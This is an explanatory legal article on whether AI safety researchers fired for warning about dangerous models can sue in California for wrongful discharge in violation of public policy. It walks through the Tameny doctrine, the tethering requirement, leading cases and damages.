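# Wrongful discharge in violation of public policy as a claim for fired AI safety staff

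## What is a wrongful discharge claim, and why did courts create it?

Wrongful discharge in violation of public policy is a claim that lets a fired employee collect damages when the reason for the firing violates a policy found in law. It is an exception to the ordinary American rule that an employer may fire a worker for any reason or none. Courts in most US states recognise the claim in some form. California's version matters most to AI staff because so many AI developers have offices there. Lawyers in the state call it a Tameny claim, after a 1980 decision about an oil company and its gasoline prices. Safety staff look for dangers in their own company's products, which can bring them into conflict with their employer. If the company fires one of them for reporting a danger, a Tameny claim is among the first things a lawyer will consider.

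### At-will employment

Most American employees have no contract for a fixed period. The law treats such a job as employment at will, which either side may end at any time without giving a reason. California wrote this rule into section 2922 of its Labor Code, which requires whoever ends the job to give notice.

The at-will rule depends on what the employer promised. A company that hires someone for two years and fires them in the third month without good reason has broken its word, but a company that never said how long the job would last has not. Employers also like the rule because, according to a law review casenote, *Gantt v. Sentry Insurance*, it leaves the decision to keep or fire a worker with the party best placed to judge what is efficient. The rule does not require a firing to be fair. Under section 2922 alone, an AI company could fire a safety researcher for being pessimistic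 in meetings, or for correctly identifying a problem before others recognized it.

Legislatures have made exceptions to the at-will rule. *Wrongful termination in violation of public policy* (Glick, 2015), an outline for practising lawyers, lists the main statutory exceptions in California: the laws against discrimination, the family and medical leave law, and section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower statute. Courts created the public policy exception themselves, beginning with a case in which an employer allegedly wanted a worker to commit a crime.

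### Perjury and gasoline prices

Peter Petermann had worked for almost ten years as a business agent for a local branch of the Teamsters union when a committee of the California Assembly subpoenaed him in 1955. By his account, the union's secretary-treasurer told him to lie to the committee. He answered truthfully, and the union fired him the next day. Two days earlier the same official had called his work "highly satisfactory". The trial court ruled for the union without hearing evidence, on the theory that an employer can end an at-will job for any reason. The California Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in *Petermann v. International Brotherhood of Teamsters* (1959).

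Perjury is a crime in California, and so is asking someone else to commit it. The court accepted that the threat of prosecution would often be enough to deter perjury, but a worker who could lose a livelihood for telling the truth would still have a strong reason to lie. It reasoned that, to give the policy against perjury its full effect, the civil law had to bar employers from firing workers for telling the truth. No statute stated this limit on firing, and the court inferred it from the purpose of the Penal Code sections on perjury and soliciting perjury.

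The limits of this reasoning were unclear. The California Court of Appeal admitted that nobody could define public policy precisely, and it repeated an old description that covered whatever "contravenes good morals or any established interests of society". Under a test that loose, an employee could make a case against almost any reckless conduct by an AI company. California has since narrowed the test by requiring the policy to come from a constitution, a statute or a regulation that carries out a statute. This is called the tethering requirement.

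The union later said at trial that it had fired Petermann for dishonest conduct and for false statements about its lawyer. After four days of evidence, the judge found that it had actually fired him for refusing to commit perjury. The judge awarded him $50,000, of which $32,000 was for pay he had already lost and the rest was for pay he would have earned later. The California Court of Appeal upheld the award in 1963, in a second decision also named *Petermann v. International Brotherhood of Teamsters*.

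Gordon Tameny's case settled what sort of claim wrongful discharge was. Atlantic Richfield, the oil company known as Arco, hired him in 1960 and later made him its representative to independent service stations around Bakersfield. According to his complaint, Arco pressed him in the early 1970s to threaten and cajole the station owners into cutting their prices to a level Arco chose. He refused. Arco fired him in March 1975 and recorded the reasons as incompetence and unsatisfactory performance. Arco then filed a demurrer, a motion arguing that a complaint fails in law even if every fact in it is true. The California Supreme Court therefore assumed Tameny's account was true and decided only what it would entitle him to, so *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield Co* (1980) contains no finding that Arco fixed prices.

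By then Arco had conceded that firing a worker for refusing to commit a crime was unlawful, and argued only that the worker's remedy lay in contract. Under a contract claim, Tameny could not have recovered punitive damages or the wider compensation that tort law allows. He had already dropped his contract count, so if Arco was right, he had no claim left.

The California Supreme Court ruled for Tameny. A contract duty exists because someone made a promise, whereas the law imposes a tort duty for reasons of social policy, whatever the parties agreed. Arco therefore had a duty not to fire people for refusing to break antitrust law, even though it had never promised this. The duty bound every employer, because the state's criminal statutes would be weaker without it. An employment contract did not rule out a tort claim. The court cited an 1896 case in which a passenger with a ticket, which was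 a contract, could still sue in tort after a railway wrongly put the passenger off a train.

Modern offer letters commonly state that the job is at will, as Tameny's was. That statement does not defeat a Tameny claim, because the claim does not depend on what the letter promises.

Two of the seven justices did not join the majority's reasoning. Justice Manuel agreed that Tameny should win, but would have relied on a section of the Labor Code that excuses employees from obeying unlawful orders, rather than on what he called the "vague and ill-defined dictates" of public policy. Justice Clark dissented. He argued that the legislature had laid down the at-will rule and listed its exceptions, and that judges who added another were making law. He also read *Petermann* as a contract case that gave no hint of tort liability. His worry about judges inventing policy persisted, and the tethering requirement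 is largely a response to it. In 1998, the California Supreme Court's *Green v. Ralee Engineering Co* allowed some regulations to count as sources of policy, but still described the whole claim as a "narrow exception".

### What the employee must prove

California judges explain the claim to juries in standard words, which come from the policymaking body of the state's courts. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 2430. Wrongful Discharge in Violation of Public Policy* (2025), the employee must prove that:

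1. the employee worked for the defendant;
2. the defendant discharged the employee;
3. the alleged violation of public policy, such as the employee's refusal to fix prices, was a substantial motivating reason for the discharge;
4. the employee suffered harm; and
5. the discharge was a substantial factor in causing that harm.

The council last revised this wording in 2020, and the supplement that the Judicial Council of California (2026) approved in July leaves it alone.

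The judge and jury each decide part of the third element. The judge first decides whether the alleged reason, if true, would violate public policy. If it would, the jury decides whether that reason actually motivated the employer, which is hard to show when the company has given a different one. Because the judge's part is a question of law, a company can raise it at the start with a demurrer, and the case can end before anyone testifies. An AI researcher could lose at this stage even with emails proving why the company fired them.

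### Who can sue, and whom

Only employees can bring the claim, which excludes independent contractors, as Glick notes. To decide who counts as an employee for this claim, courts look mainly at how much control the business has over the way a person works. *Wrongful Termination Law in California*, a guide by the law firm Work Lawyers, contrasts this with the test for most Labor Code claims, which presumes that a worker is an employee until the business proves otherwise. A specialist who tests an AI model for dangerous behaviour under a consulting agreement, with their own methods and hours, probably could not bring the claim.

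Public employees cannot sue their agencies on this theory either, because California public bodies are liable only where a statute says so. Rejected job applicants also seem unable to use it. Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a guide for employers, reports a ruling that a person refused a job because of race had remedies under statute but no tort claim. The theory therefore offers little to a researcher whom other companies quietly decline to hire after a public quarrel.

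Fixed-term contracts also limit the claim. In a 2012 television case that the Judicial Council of California quotes in its notes, a producer chose not to renew a contract for another season, perhaps because the other party had complained about unsafe working conditions. The court held that letting a contract expire is not a tort. This matters for people on one-year research fellowships at AI companies, if the fellowship counts as employment in the first place. A demotion can support a claim, however, and the instruction allows judges to adapt the wording for it.

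The fired employee can sue only the employer. Even when a manager or chief executive orders the firing for a forbidden reason, the law treats the tort as the company's.

### When quitting counts as a firing

Safety staff in a dispute with an AI company may resign before the company fires them. California law sometimes treats a resignation as a discharge, under a doctrine called constructive discharge, but the test is hard to meet. Under the leading case, the California Supreme Court's *Turner v. Anheuser-Busch, Inc.* (1994), the employer must have deliberately created, or knowingly allowed, conditions so intolerable that a reasonable person in the employee's place would feel compelled to resign. Someone in authority must actually have known about the conditions, not merely have had reason to know, so in practice the employee should complain before leaving. Justice Kennard objected in dissent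 that this requirement rewards employers who avoid finding out.

In 1984, James Turner reported what he believed were illegal sales practices at the brewer where he worked. Four years later, after a run of good reviews, he received a poor one and resigned within a week. He admitted that he expected to be fired and thought he would do better in court if he resigned first. The California Supreme Court ruled against him, saying that an employee cannot simply "quit and sue" and that one bad review is part of working life. It also said that illegal conduct in a workplace does not by itself make the job intolerable, at least where nobody asks the employee to take part. That point bears directly on resignations over AI safety.

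A researcher who resigns in protest because the company is, in their view, racing towards disaster therefore has a weak claim. The claim is stronger if the company orders the researcher to commit a crime. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 2432. Constructive Discharge in Violation of Public Policy* (2025) notes that a single ultimatum to do so may be enough for constructive discharge. Even then, constructive discharge only means that the law treats the resignation as a firing, and the employee still has to show that the firing violated public policy.

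### What a winner recovers

Damages for wrongful discharge start with lost pay. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3903P. Damages From Employer for Wrongful Discharge (Economic Damage)* (2025) tells jurors to work out what the employee would have earned up to the trial, including benefits and raises. They then add the present value of future pay for as long as the job was reasonably certain to last, considering factors such as the employee's age and performance and the employer's business prospects.

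The jury subtracts from this amount what the employee earned elsewhere or could have earned with reasonable effort. The employer has to prove that figure, and a job the employee never took counts only if it was comparable to the old one, according to the notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3963. Affirmative Defense*. California's appeal courts disagree about whether to subtract wages the employee actually earned in an inferior job. This could matter to a researcher who moves from an AI company to a nonprofit at a fraction of the salary.

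Fired staff at AI companies may lose more in shares than in salary. Suppose a hypothetical researcher earns $300,000 a year and holds $2.4 million in unvested shares, which become the researcher's property in equal parts over the next three years only if the job continues. The company fires the researcher, who finds work six months later at the same salary but without shares, and so loses $150,000 in salary. If the jury accepts that the old job was reasonably certain to last three more years, the lost shares add $2.4 million, or 94 percent of the total, leaving aside discounting and any change in the share price. If the jury accepts only one more year, the shares still account for $800,000 of the $950,000 total.

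The instruction does not mention shares. The argument for including them rests on a 1970 decision, quoted in the instruction's notes, that "wages" in a wrongful discharge case include the other benefits in an employee's compensation. A company would certainly dispute the value of the shares and how long the employee would have stayed. Shares in a private company have no daily market value.

Because the claim is a tort, the jury can also award money for emotional distress. It can award punitive damages only if the employer's conduct was worse than negligent or reckless, because the legislature did not want to punish employers for negligence or recklessness alone.

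The employee has two years to sue. Until 2002 the limit was one year, as the California Court of Appeal held in *Barton v. New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc* (1996). The legislature then added *§ 335.1* (2002) to the California Code of Civil Procedure, which allows two years for injuries to a person caused by someone else's wrongful act, and Glick gives two years as the limit for wrongful termination. Glick also points out that an employee who has a good discrimination claim but missed the deadline for the required administrative complaint can still use this tort.

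One weakness of the claim is that an employee who wins normally has to pay their lawyer out of the award. American courts leave each side to pay its own lawyer unless a statute or contract provides otherwise, and no statute created this tort. A lawyer working for a percentage of the award will therefore consider how much the employee lost, and a junior employee with few shares may struggle to find a lawyer.

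A wrongful discharge claim requires that the firing offended some public policy. Petermann could point to the Penal Code, and Tameny to state and federal antitrust law. A researcher who warns that a model might one day help to kill thousands of people may be describing something far worse than price-fixing, but the company may have broken no rule in building the model. That leaves open what law an employer offends by firing someone for such a warning.

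## Which laws count as public policy in California?

Under the tethering requirement, an employee who brings a Tameny claim must identify the law containing the public policy that the firing violated. A danger that no law addresses cannot support the claim, even if it threatens many people.

### Why the policy must come from written law

The tethering requirement comes from *Gantt v. Sentry Insurance*, a 1992 California Supreme Court decision. Vincent Gantt managed sales at the insurer's Sacramento office. A colleague, Joyce Bruno, told him that another manager was sexually harassing her, and he reported it to the company more than once. Sentry later fired Bruno, who complained to the state agency that investigates discrimination. Gantt came to believe that Sentry's in-house lawyer wanted him to change his account, and he secretly met the agency's investigator before his official interview.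 Less than two months after the interview, Sentry demoted him. He left for another company, sued, and won $1.34 million from a jury.

A section of California's Government Code makes it a crime to obstruct the agency's investigations. This gave Gantt a clear policy source and made his case closely resemble that of Petermann, whose union wanted him to lie to legislators. The court could have decided the case on that basis, but it had also asked both sides to argue whether public policy must always come from a constitution or statute. Courts across the country disagreed on this. New Jersey's highest court accepted regulations, judicial decisions and sometimes a professional code of ethics as sources. Wisconsin's accepted only constitutions and statutes, and California adopted the same limit.

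The court limited the claim to policies found in a constitution or statute partly to keep judges out of lawmaking, which had been Justice Clark's worry in Tameny's case. Under that limit, a judge is less likely to mistake a personal preference for public policy. The court also wanted employers to have notice. It thought it fair to expect them to know the fundamental policies in those texts, and a company that obeyed the law would have nothing to fear from the limited claim.

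Both reasons count against an AI researcher who relies only on scientific evidence of danger. Even if the evidence is excellent, a judge who treated it as public policy would be deciding how much risk society should accept from AI, and the company would learn only in court that firing the researcher was unlawful.

Justice Kennard agreed that Gantt should win but objected to the new rule. Gantt had never relied on a policy from outside the statutes, so Kennard considered the rule dicta, meaning remarks the court did not need to decide the case. She also thought the rule was wrong, because courts had long found public policy in judicial decisions, executive orders, regulations and rules of professional conduct, and she saw nothing unfair in holding employers to those. The court later accepted regulations, but it has not adopted the rest of her list in the decisions discussed here. A president's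 or governor's order on AI safety would therefore probably not support a claim unless a statute or regulation backed it.

### The four requirements

The California Supreme Court's *Stevenson v. Superior Court (Huntington Memorial Hospital)* (1997) turned these ideas into a test. To support a claim, the policy must be:

1. set out in a constitution or statute;
2. public, in the sense that it benefits society and not just an individual;
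3. well established at the time of the firing; and
4. substantial and fundamental.

A hospital fired Joan Stevenson at 60, after she had worked there for more than 30 years. She said it fired her because of her age. The court easily found three of the requirements met, because a California statute bans age discrimination, most Californians are or will become workers over 40, and the ban had been in force in various forms since 1961.

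The fourth requirement was harder to apply. The court admitted that it had never set a test for when a policy is fundamental, so it looked for signs that this one was. Age discrimination resembled race and sex discrimination, which everyone agreed were against fundamental policy. The legislature had re-enacted the ban at least twice, and more than 30 other sections of California's codes dealt with age discrimination in areas such as housing and health care. Congress and 45 other states had passed similar laws.

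A new law on AI safety would show few of these signs, since it would have a short history and perhaps no equivalent in most states. It could still qualify, because the court was explaining why one policy qualified and did not require every policy to show the same signs. There is also an obvious argument that a law meant to prevent mass deaths is fundamental.

A recent law could also have trouble meeting the third requirement. The court first wrote that the policy must have been "articulated" when the employer fired the employee, and later in the same opinion that it must have been "well established". A statute that took effect three months before a firing was already articulated, but an employer could argue that it was not yet well established. A law passed after the firing was neither. The difference in wording did not affect the outcome in Stevenson's case.

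A public policy claim based on a statute is subject to the statute's limits. California's ban on age discrimination does not apply to employers with fewer than five workers. In *Jennings v. Marralle* (1994), the California Supreme Court refused to let an employee of such a business sue in tort for age discrimination, because no other law forbade it. The court applied similar reasoning in a 2002 case against Union Oil. The statute did not cover benefits such as help with the cost of education, so the public policy drawn from it did not cover them either. If a safety law exempted small AI developers, a researcher fired by one of them probably could not base a claim on that law.

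### Reports that serve only the employer

A statute that protects only private interests cannot support a public policy claim. The leading example is the California Supreme Court's decision in *Foley v. Interactive Data Corp.* (1988). Daniel Foley managed Interactive Data's Los Angeles branch. According to his complaint, he learned that the FBI was investigating his new supervisor for embezzling from a previous employer, Bank of America. In January 1983 he told a vice president, who advised him to forget what he had heard. In March the company paid him a merit bonus of $6,762, and two days later it forced him out.

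Foley argued that the law obliges employees to pass on information their employer needs. The court was unsure whether any statute imposed that duty but decided it did not matter, because an employee who performs the duty benefits the employer, and the employer can choose to do without the benefit.

The court also suggested a way to tell public interests from private ones, in a footnote that the California Supreme Court quoted ten years later. A judge can ask whether the employer and employee could lawfully have agreed to the opposite. Foley's company could validly have agreed with him in advance that he should not report damaging information about colleagues, but Arco could not validly have required Tameny by contract to fix prices.

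An AI company could use *Foley* against its safety staff by arguing that it pays them to find faults in its models, that their reports help it make better products, and that it may ignore or dismiss an adviser whose advice it does not want. The researcher would answer that the danger falls on the public. The footnote is of limited help. If a contract forbade researchers to tell management that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, many people would find it appalling, but a judge would still need a legal reason to call it void. In 1991 the California Court of Appeal said that an agreement to keep quiet inside a company about reasonably suspected crimes would raise serious public concerns. But it was referring to ongoing crimes, whereas Foley had reported a suspected past crime with a different victim.

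The line between public and private is sometimes fine. In the California Court of Appeal's *Ferrick v. Santa Clara University* (2014), an employee had reported some of her supervisor's alleged wrongdoing to the university's management. The California Workplace Law Blog's *Not All Supervisor Misconduct Violates Public Policy Sufficiently to Support Whistleblowing Claims* reports that the court rejected her attempt to base the claim on embezzlement, tax evasion and other financial improprieties. But it let her proceed on an allegation that the supervisor took kickbacks for placing the university's tenants with a private landlord, because that gave her reason to suspect commercial bribery, a crime under section 641.3 of the Penal Code.

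### The inspector and the aircraft parts

The case closest to an AI safety dispute is *Green v. Ralee Engineering Co.*, about an employee whose job was to find dangerous faults in his employer's products. Ralee made fuselage and wing components. Richard Green had worked there as a quality control inspector since 1968, and in the early 1990s his team checked parts before Ralee shipped them to Boeing, Northrop and other companies.

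Green said he noticed in 1990 that Ralee was shipping parts that had failed his team's inspections. He complained to supervisors, managers and the company's president, but never to the government. Ralee corrected its practice for Northrop but continued to send defective parts to Boeing, so he began photocopying inspection reports as proof. In March 1991 Ralee closed the night shift, blaming a fall in orders, and dismissed him. It kept several other night-shift inspectors, some of them less experienced.

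Ralee asked the trial judge to end the case without a trial. It argued that even if it had fired Green for his complaints, the firing was lawful, because no constitutional or statutory provision specifically prohibited its inspection and shipping practices. Green had cited the Federal Aviation Act without naming a section. The judge ruled for Ralee. The California Court of Appeal found federal regulations relevant to Green's complaint through its own research, asked both sides to address them, and reversed the ruling. In 1998 the California Supreme Court upheld that decision by five votes to two.

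The majority connected Green's inspections at Ralee's factory to a policy set by Congress. In the Act, Congress directed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to promote safe flight by setting minimum standards for the design, materials and construction of aircraft. The FAA then adopted a regulation that required manufacturers such as Boeing to submit their inspection procedures for approval, including those for parts made by suppliers. The procedures had to ensure that each part matched the approved design and was safe to use, which was also the purpose of Green's inspections.

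The majority concluded from this that regulations can express public policy if a statute with a public purpose authorizes an agency to make them, and the agency stays within its authority and carries out that purpose. This answered the concern about judges making law, because the legislature had chosen the policy and the agency had only filled in the details. The majority also thought employers had enough notice, since no reasonable parts manufacturer could read these regulations and believe itself free to supply defective parts. It relied as well on section 1102.5, in which California's legislature had protected employees who reported breaches of regulations to the government. The section as it then stood did not protect Green, who had reported only to his employer, but it suggested that the legislature thought some regulations important enough to encourage employees to report breaches.

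Ralee also objected that the Act and its regulations were federal, and that neither banned retaliation nor let a fired employee sue. The majority rejected these objections, reasoning that employers must know the fundamental policies of the nation as well as the state, and that Tameny himself had relied partly on federal antitrust law. A researcher in California can therefore cite a federal safety law as a source of public policy even if Congress gave employees no right to sue under it.

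The majority accepted only regulations that implement an important statutory objective and protect the public, and judges must decide which ones qualify. Aviation safety qualified easily because a defective part can cause many casualties at once, which made the interest both public and fundamental. The same would be true of an AI system that could kill large numbers of people, so a researcher who warns of catastrophe should seldom have trouble meeting the second and fourth requirements. The first requirement is harder to meet. Green had a regulation about inspecting aircraft parts, but the researcher may have nothing comparable.

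The weak point in Green's case was that the regulation applied to Boeing, not Ralee. The majority answered that Ralee could still undermine it. If Green's account was true, Ralee had arguably misrepresented the safety of its parts, and Boeing would then have passed the false information on to the FAA. The court sent the case back to determine whether Ralee had shipped defective parts and whether it had fired Green for complaining.

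Justice Baxter based his dissent on this weak point. He objected that employers would now have to know the rules for every company they do business with, as well as those for their own industry. The FAA had chosen to supervise the main manufacturers and leave suppliers to them, and he thought judges should not extend the policy further. He compared Ralee to the small employer in the 1994 age discrimination case, which the court had refused to hold to a law that did not apply to it. He also complained that the majority gave no usable standard for deciding which of many thousands of regulations express a fundamental policy. Justice Brown agreed with him and, in her own dissent, compared the majority's handling of precedent to Harry Houdini's work.

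Baxter was right that the majority left the boundary vague, but his comparison with the small employer is less convincing. The legislature had expressly exempted small businesses from the ban on age discrimination, whereas the FAA had required Boeing to account for its suppliers' parts, so the agency plainly cared what companies like Ralee did. An AI developer could be in Ralee's position if it sells software to a regulated manufacturer, for example for use in aircraft or medical devices. A developer that offers a general chatbot to the public usually has no regulated customer whose safety approval depends on the chatbot.

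Baxter's dissent also casts doubt on claims that rest only on a broad statement of legislative purpose. He wrote that the policy of promoting air safety was too general to enforce by itself through employment lawsuits, and he thought the majority had implicitly accepted this. The majority did not say so, and at one point it wrote that Green based his case on the policy Congress declared in the Act itself. But it spent much of its opinion on the regulation, which would have been unnecessary if the Act's general purpose were enough.

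### How specific the provision must be

Two cases about children show how closely the provision must fit the facts. In the first, the California Court of Appeal's *Scott v. Phoenix Schools, Inc.* (2009), the employee relied on a regulation with numerical requirements. Jennifer Scott directed a preschool in Rocklin. In the summer of 2006, she told a mother that the school had no room for her two-year-old. A few days later, a colleague told the parents that places were available, and the father sent the company an angry email. The company fired Scott, who had worked there for 13 years, for failing to enroll the child.

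California's regulations required one teacher for every 12 children, or one fully qualified teacher and an aide for up to 18. The class the child would have joined had recently lost two teachers and had only an aide permanently assigned to it. Eighteen children were already due to attend on two days a week, so adding another child on those days would have required a second qualified teacher. Witnesses testified that the school was already breaking the ratios at times.

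The jury awarded Scott $1,108,247 in compensation and $750,000 in punitive damages. The company argued on appeal that the ratios varied too much to express a fundamental policy, since a single adult could supervise 24 children at nap time. The California Court of Appeal disagreed because a child day care statute authorized the ratios, and they were evidently meant to keep children safe and properly supervised. The ratios were also clear, had existed since 1985, and were well known to the company's managers. The court upheld the compensation but struck out the punitive damages, because a wrongful firing does not by itself prove malice or oppression, and the company had never hidden its reason for firing her.

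Scott's evidence was less precise than the regulation. Nobody proved which days the parents wanted, and on some days the school could have taken another child without more staff. The court still let the jury infer that enrolling the child would have broken the rule. An employee may therefore be able to win with imperfect proof of a violation if the rule itself is clear.

James Carter's evidence of harm was more dramatic, but he had no rule that covered it. He taught and coached basketball at a high school near San Diego, where the football coach advised a student to gain weight with protein drinks containing creatine, a legal supplement. About a week after drinking one, the student developed kidney problems and went to hospital. Carter told the school's athletic director about the coach's advice. He then moved to a school in another district, where the coach's wife was to be interim principal,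 and after two years the district ended his employment. A jury found that his report was a motivating reason for that decision and awarded him $1,185,258.

In *Carter v. Escondido Union High School District* (2007), Carter lost his entire award in the California Court of Appeal. The district was a public body, but the court ruled against him because no law supplied the public policy his claim needed. Carter relied on section 49423 of the Education Code, which allows a school nurse or other designated employee to help a pupil take prescribed medicine if the school has written statements from the doctor and a parent. State regulations defined medicine to include nutritional supplements. The trial judge had reasoned that the section, "stated another way", prohibited staff from helping without those statements.

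The California Court of Appeal refused to read section 49423 as a prohibition. The legislature had written the section to permit something, with no penalty for anyone who ignored it, and an employer could not tell from it what was forbidden. Even the trial judge's version would not have covered the coach, who had suggested that a student buy a drink and had given him no medicine at school. If the section banned that suggestion, it would also ban a teacher from recommending vitamins or hand lotion. The court accepted that there might be good reasons to stop coaches from recommending such products, and that the district's decision might have been "arbitrary, misguided and petty", but it left the remedy to the legislature.

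Scott won and Carter lost because only Scott could cite a rule with a numerical limit, even though the harm in Carter's case was more serious. A student there had gone to hospital, while Scott had prevented an overcrowded classroom before anyone was hurt. For an AI researcher, a rule that requires a particular test or report may therefore be more useful than a statute that says only in general terms that AI should be safe.

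Criminal penalties also help show that a policy is fundamental, though they are not essential. The court in Carter's case quoted an earlier decision that called the prospect of such penalties a "significant factor" in finding a policy fundamental. In Scott's case, a breach of the ratios exposed only the school to a fine.

### Professional codes, company policies and general appeals to safety

Some courts elsewhere treat a profession's ethical code as a source of public policy, but California does so only when the code has the force of law. In 1994 the California Supreme Court let in-house lawyers sue if their employer fired them for following a mandatory rule of professional conduct. Four years later, in Green's case, it explained how that ruling fit the tethering requirement: the State Bar had adopted the rules under a statute, the court had approved them, and they bound every lawyer in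 the state. A voluntary code from a computing or engineering society has no such legal backing. An AI researcher who refuses an assignment because such a code forbids it would need another source of public policy.

Whether government guidelines count as public policy is less clear. The court in Scott's case cited with approval a 1987 federal decision about an insurance employee who complained of excessive workloads. State guidelines set a maximum of 250 claims per employee, and the insurer required staff to handle as many as 800. The federal court allowed the employee's wrongful discharge claim. But it ruled five years before *Gantt v. Sentry Insurance*, so its decision may not support a claim today based on an AI guideline that no statute requires anyone to follow.

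A company's own policies do not count either. James Turner, who resigned from the brewer Anheuser-Busch after a bad review, had complained that the company was breaking its internal rules and its agreements with unions. The California Supreme Court said that wrongful discharge is "not a vehicle for enforcement of an employer's internal policies". In Carter's case, the California Court of Appeal likewise found that officials' opinions could not create a public policy. The superintendent had testified that he would not want teachers to provide weight-gain supplements, and the commissioner of a school sports federation had testified that he would not condone recommending them.

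This rule affects AI companies that publish their own safety policies. Suppose a company promises to test every new model for its ability to help with cyberattacks, then skips the test to meet a release date and fires the researcher who objects. The broken promise alone would not support a Tameny claim, even if the company had made it publicly and often.

The answer may change if the law requires the company to have the policy. Ralee argued that Green had complained only about its internal inspection practices, as Turner had complained about internal rules at the brewery. The California Supreme Court rejected the comparison because Ralee's quality controls were part of a system that Congress and the FAA had set up to make aircraft safe. A researcher who complains about a skipped test would therefore benefit from knowing whether any statute or regulation required the company to run it.

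The courts use strong language about safety in these opinions, but a general appeal to safety has little legal force. In Green's case, the court repeated an old statement that no public policy is more important than "the effective protection of the lives and property of citizens". A lawyer for an AI researcher would certainly quote that statement, but the court used it to explain why a particular regulation mattered, not as a substitute for one.

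Vague citations fail for a similar reason. Turner alleged violations of "Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms laws" without naming any, and the court complained that it had to guess which policies he meant. Green cited a whole Act of Congress, and he might have lost if the Court of Appeal had not looked up the regulations itself. A researcher's lawyer cannot count on that help and would do better to identify the exact section, and the words in it that the company's conduct violated, before filing the complaint.

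## What must the employee have said or refused to do?

A Tameny claim depends on what the researcher said or did before the firing, although a lawyer can look for the right statute afterward. The claim protects only certain conduct, and it does not cover some warnings about serious dangers.

### Four kinds of protected conduct

When the California Supreme Court adopted the tethering requirement in *Gantt v. Sentry Insurance*, it observed that successful claims generally fell into four groups:

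1. Refusing to break a law. Petermann would not lie to legislators, and Tameny would not fix prices. An AI engineer might refuse an order to break into a rival's servers and copy its model.
2. Performing a legal duty. The usual example is jury service. A researcher might hand over test records that a court has ordered them to produce.
3. Exercising a legal right. An early California case concerned union activity, and Seyfarth Shaw includes refusing to waive a right. Section 1102.5 forbids company rules that stop employees from reporting suspected violations to the government, so a researcher might refuse to sign a confidentiality agreement containing such a rule.
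4. Reporting a suspected violation for the public's benefit. A tester might tell a manager that the company is giving a government customer false safety results in order to get paid.

The list describes past cases and does not exclude others. Joan Stevenson, who said a hospital fired her because of her age, had done none of the things on it. But safety staff will usually rely on a refusal or a report, and the two have different requirements.

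An employee who relies on a refusal must actually have refused. Aaron Killgore lost part of his case on this point in *Killgore v. SpecPro Professional Services, LLC* (2022), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. SpecPro, an environmental consultancy, was assessing the Army Reserve's plan to land helicopters at a site in Texas. Killgore learned that the Army had already flown training missions there for more than a decade, but the Army's project leader told the team to leave those flights out of the assessment. Killgore testified that he told both her and his own supervisor that this would violate federal environmental law. SpecPro fired him in June 2017, hours after the project leader complained about him at a meeting.

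The Ninth Circuit let Killgore go to trial on his claims, under section 1102.5 and in tort, that SpecPro had fired him for what he reported. It rejected his claim that he was fired for refusing to break the law, because he had worked on the assessment until his last day, though he said he never got the chance to refuse.

For refusals, section 1102.5 also requires the judge to decide whether the activity would actually have broken the law the employee identifies. A Tameny claim based on the public policy in that part of the statute would probably have the same limit. A researcher who refuses an order because of a reasonable legal mistake may therefore have no claim for the refusal, although a report based on the same mistake could be protected.

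### Suspicion without proof

The California Supreme Court said that an employee need only show that the employer fired him for reporting "reasonably based suspicions" of illegal activity. Ralee, which had employed Richard Green, the aircraft parts inspector, argued that he had shown neither a violation nor that its inspection practices were in fact hazardous. The court did not require him to prove either, because that would favour employees who waited until they had proof, by which time the harm might have happened.

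A sincere suspicion is not enough if the facts do not support it. Linda Ferrick, the Santa Clara University employee whose kickback allegation survived, had also reported that her supervisor drove a golf cart around campus with a suspended licence. The California Court of Appeal pointed out that the law she cited lets employees drive an employer's vehicle on the employer's private property, and found that she had no reasonable basis for suspecting a crime. She also alleged that he gave a limousine company cheap rent in return for free rides. But by her own account the company kept complaining that he had not paid for the rides, so they did not look like a bribe.

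The court in Ferrick's case compared each report closely with the definition of the suspected offence. In Killgore's case, the Ninth Circuit was more willing to let a jury decide whether the employee's belief was reasonable. One of Killgore's colleagues had called the omission "unethical and probably illegal", and the court treated such shared doubts as a reason to leave the question to jurors. Emails in which other researchers raise the same legal concern could therefore help an AI researcher considerably.

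The employee's motive does not matter. In the California Court of Appeal's *Mize-Kurzman v. Marin Community College District* (2012), a college dean had objected that several of her employer's policies were illegal. The trial judge told the jury that she had to have spoken for the public good and not for personal reasons. The appeal court called this an error, because employees who dislike their supervisors can still have good grounds for suspecting a violation. The dean sued under whistleblower statutes, not in tort, but one of those statutes, section 1102.5, can also supply the public policy for a Tameny claim. On this reasoning, an AI company could not defeat a claim based on a well-founded report by showing that the researcher resented the chief executive or wanted to slow the industry down.

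### Reports inside the company

AI safety staff usually take their concerns to a manager first. The leading authority for protecting such reports is the California Court of Appeal's *Collier v. Superior Court* (1991). George Collier was a regional manager at MCA, a record seller. In early 1984 he noticed that the company was sending large quantities of free promotional records to recipients who did not normally handle them. The records were not marked as promotional, so recipients could sell them or return them for credit. Collier suspected bribery and other crimes, and he told senior managers at least three times between April 10 and May 30. MCA fired him on June 8, saying he had done his job badly.

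At the time, section 1102.5 covered only reports to the government, and the trial judge dismissed Collier's tort claim. The California Court of Appeal reinstated it. The court reasoned that if the law protected only reports to outside agencies, an employee who spoke to the employer would risk being fired, while one who went to the authorities would damage relations with an employer that had not yet had a chance to solve the problem. That would leave "only one truly safe course: do nothing at all". Honest employers would also lose information they needed.

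MCA relied on *Foley*, but the court distinguished that case because Collier suspected crimes that were ongoing and harmed people outside MCA. Recording artists were losing royalties, tax authorities were losing revenue, and honest retailers had to compete with shops that got the records free. Two years earlier, a different panel had rejected a claim by an employee who reported payments to consultants who apparently did no work, where the victim was the employer itself. In Ferrick's case, the California Court of Appeal had to choose between the two panels' decisions and found Collier's better reasoned.

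Since 2014, section 1102.5 itself has protected internal reports to a person with authority over the employee, or to another employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the violation. The trial judge in Killgore's case thought a supervisor had to have the power to correct the problem, but the Ninth Circuit held that telling one's own supervisor is enough. California courts are not bound by the Ninth Circuit's reading of state law, though the statute's wording supports it. A researcher who complains only to colleagues of equal rank, for example in a private chat group, may not have reported to anyone the statute lists. The court in *Collier* did not decide whether a company may require employees to report suspected crimes to designated staff.

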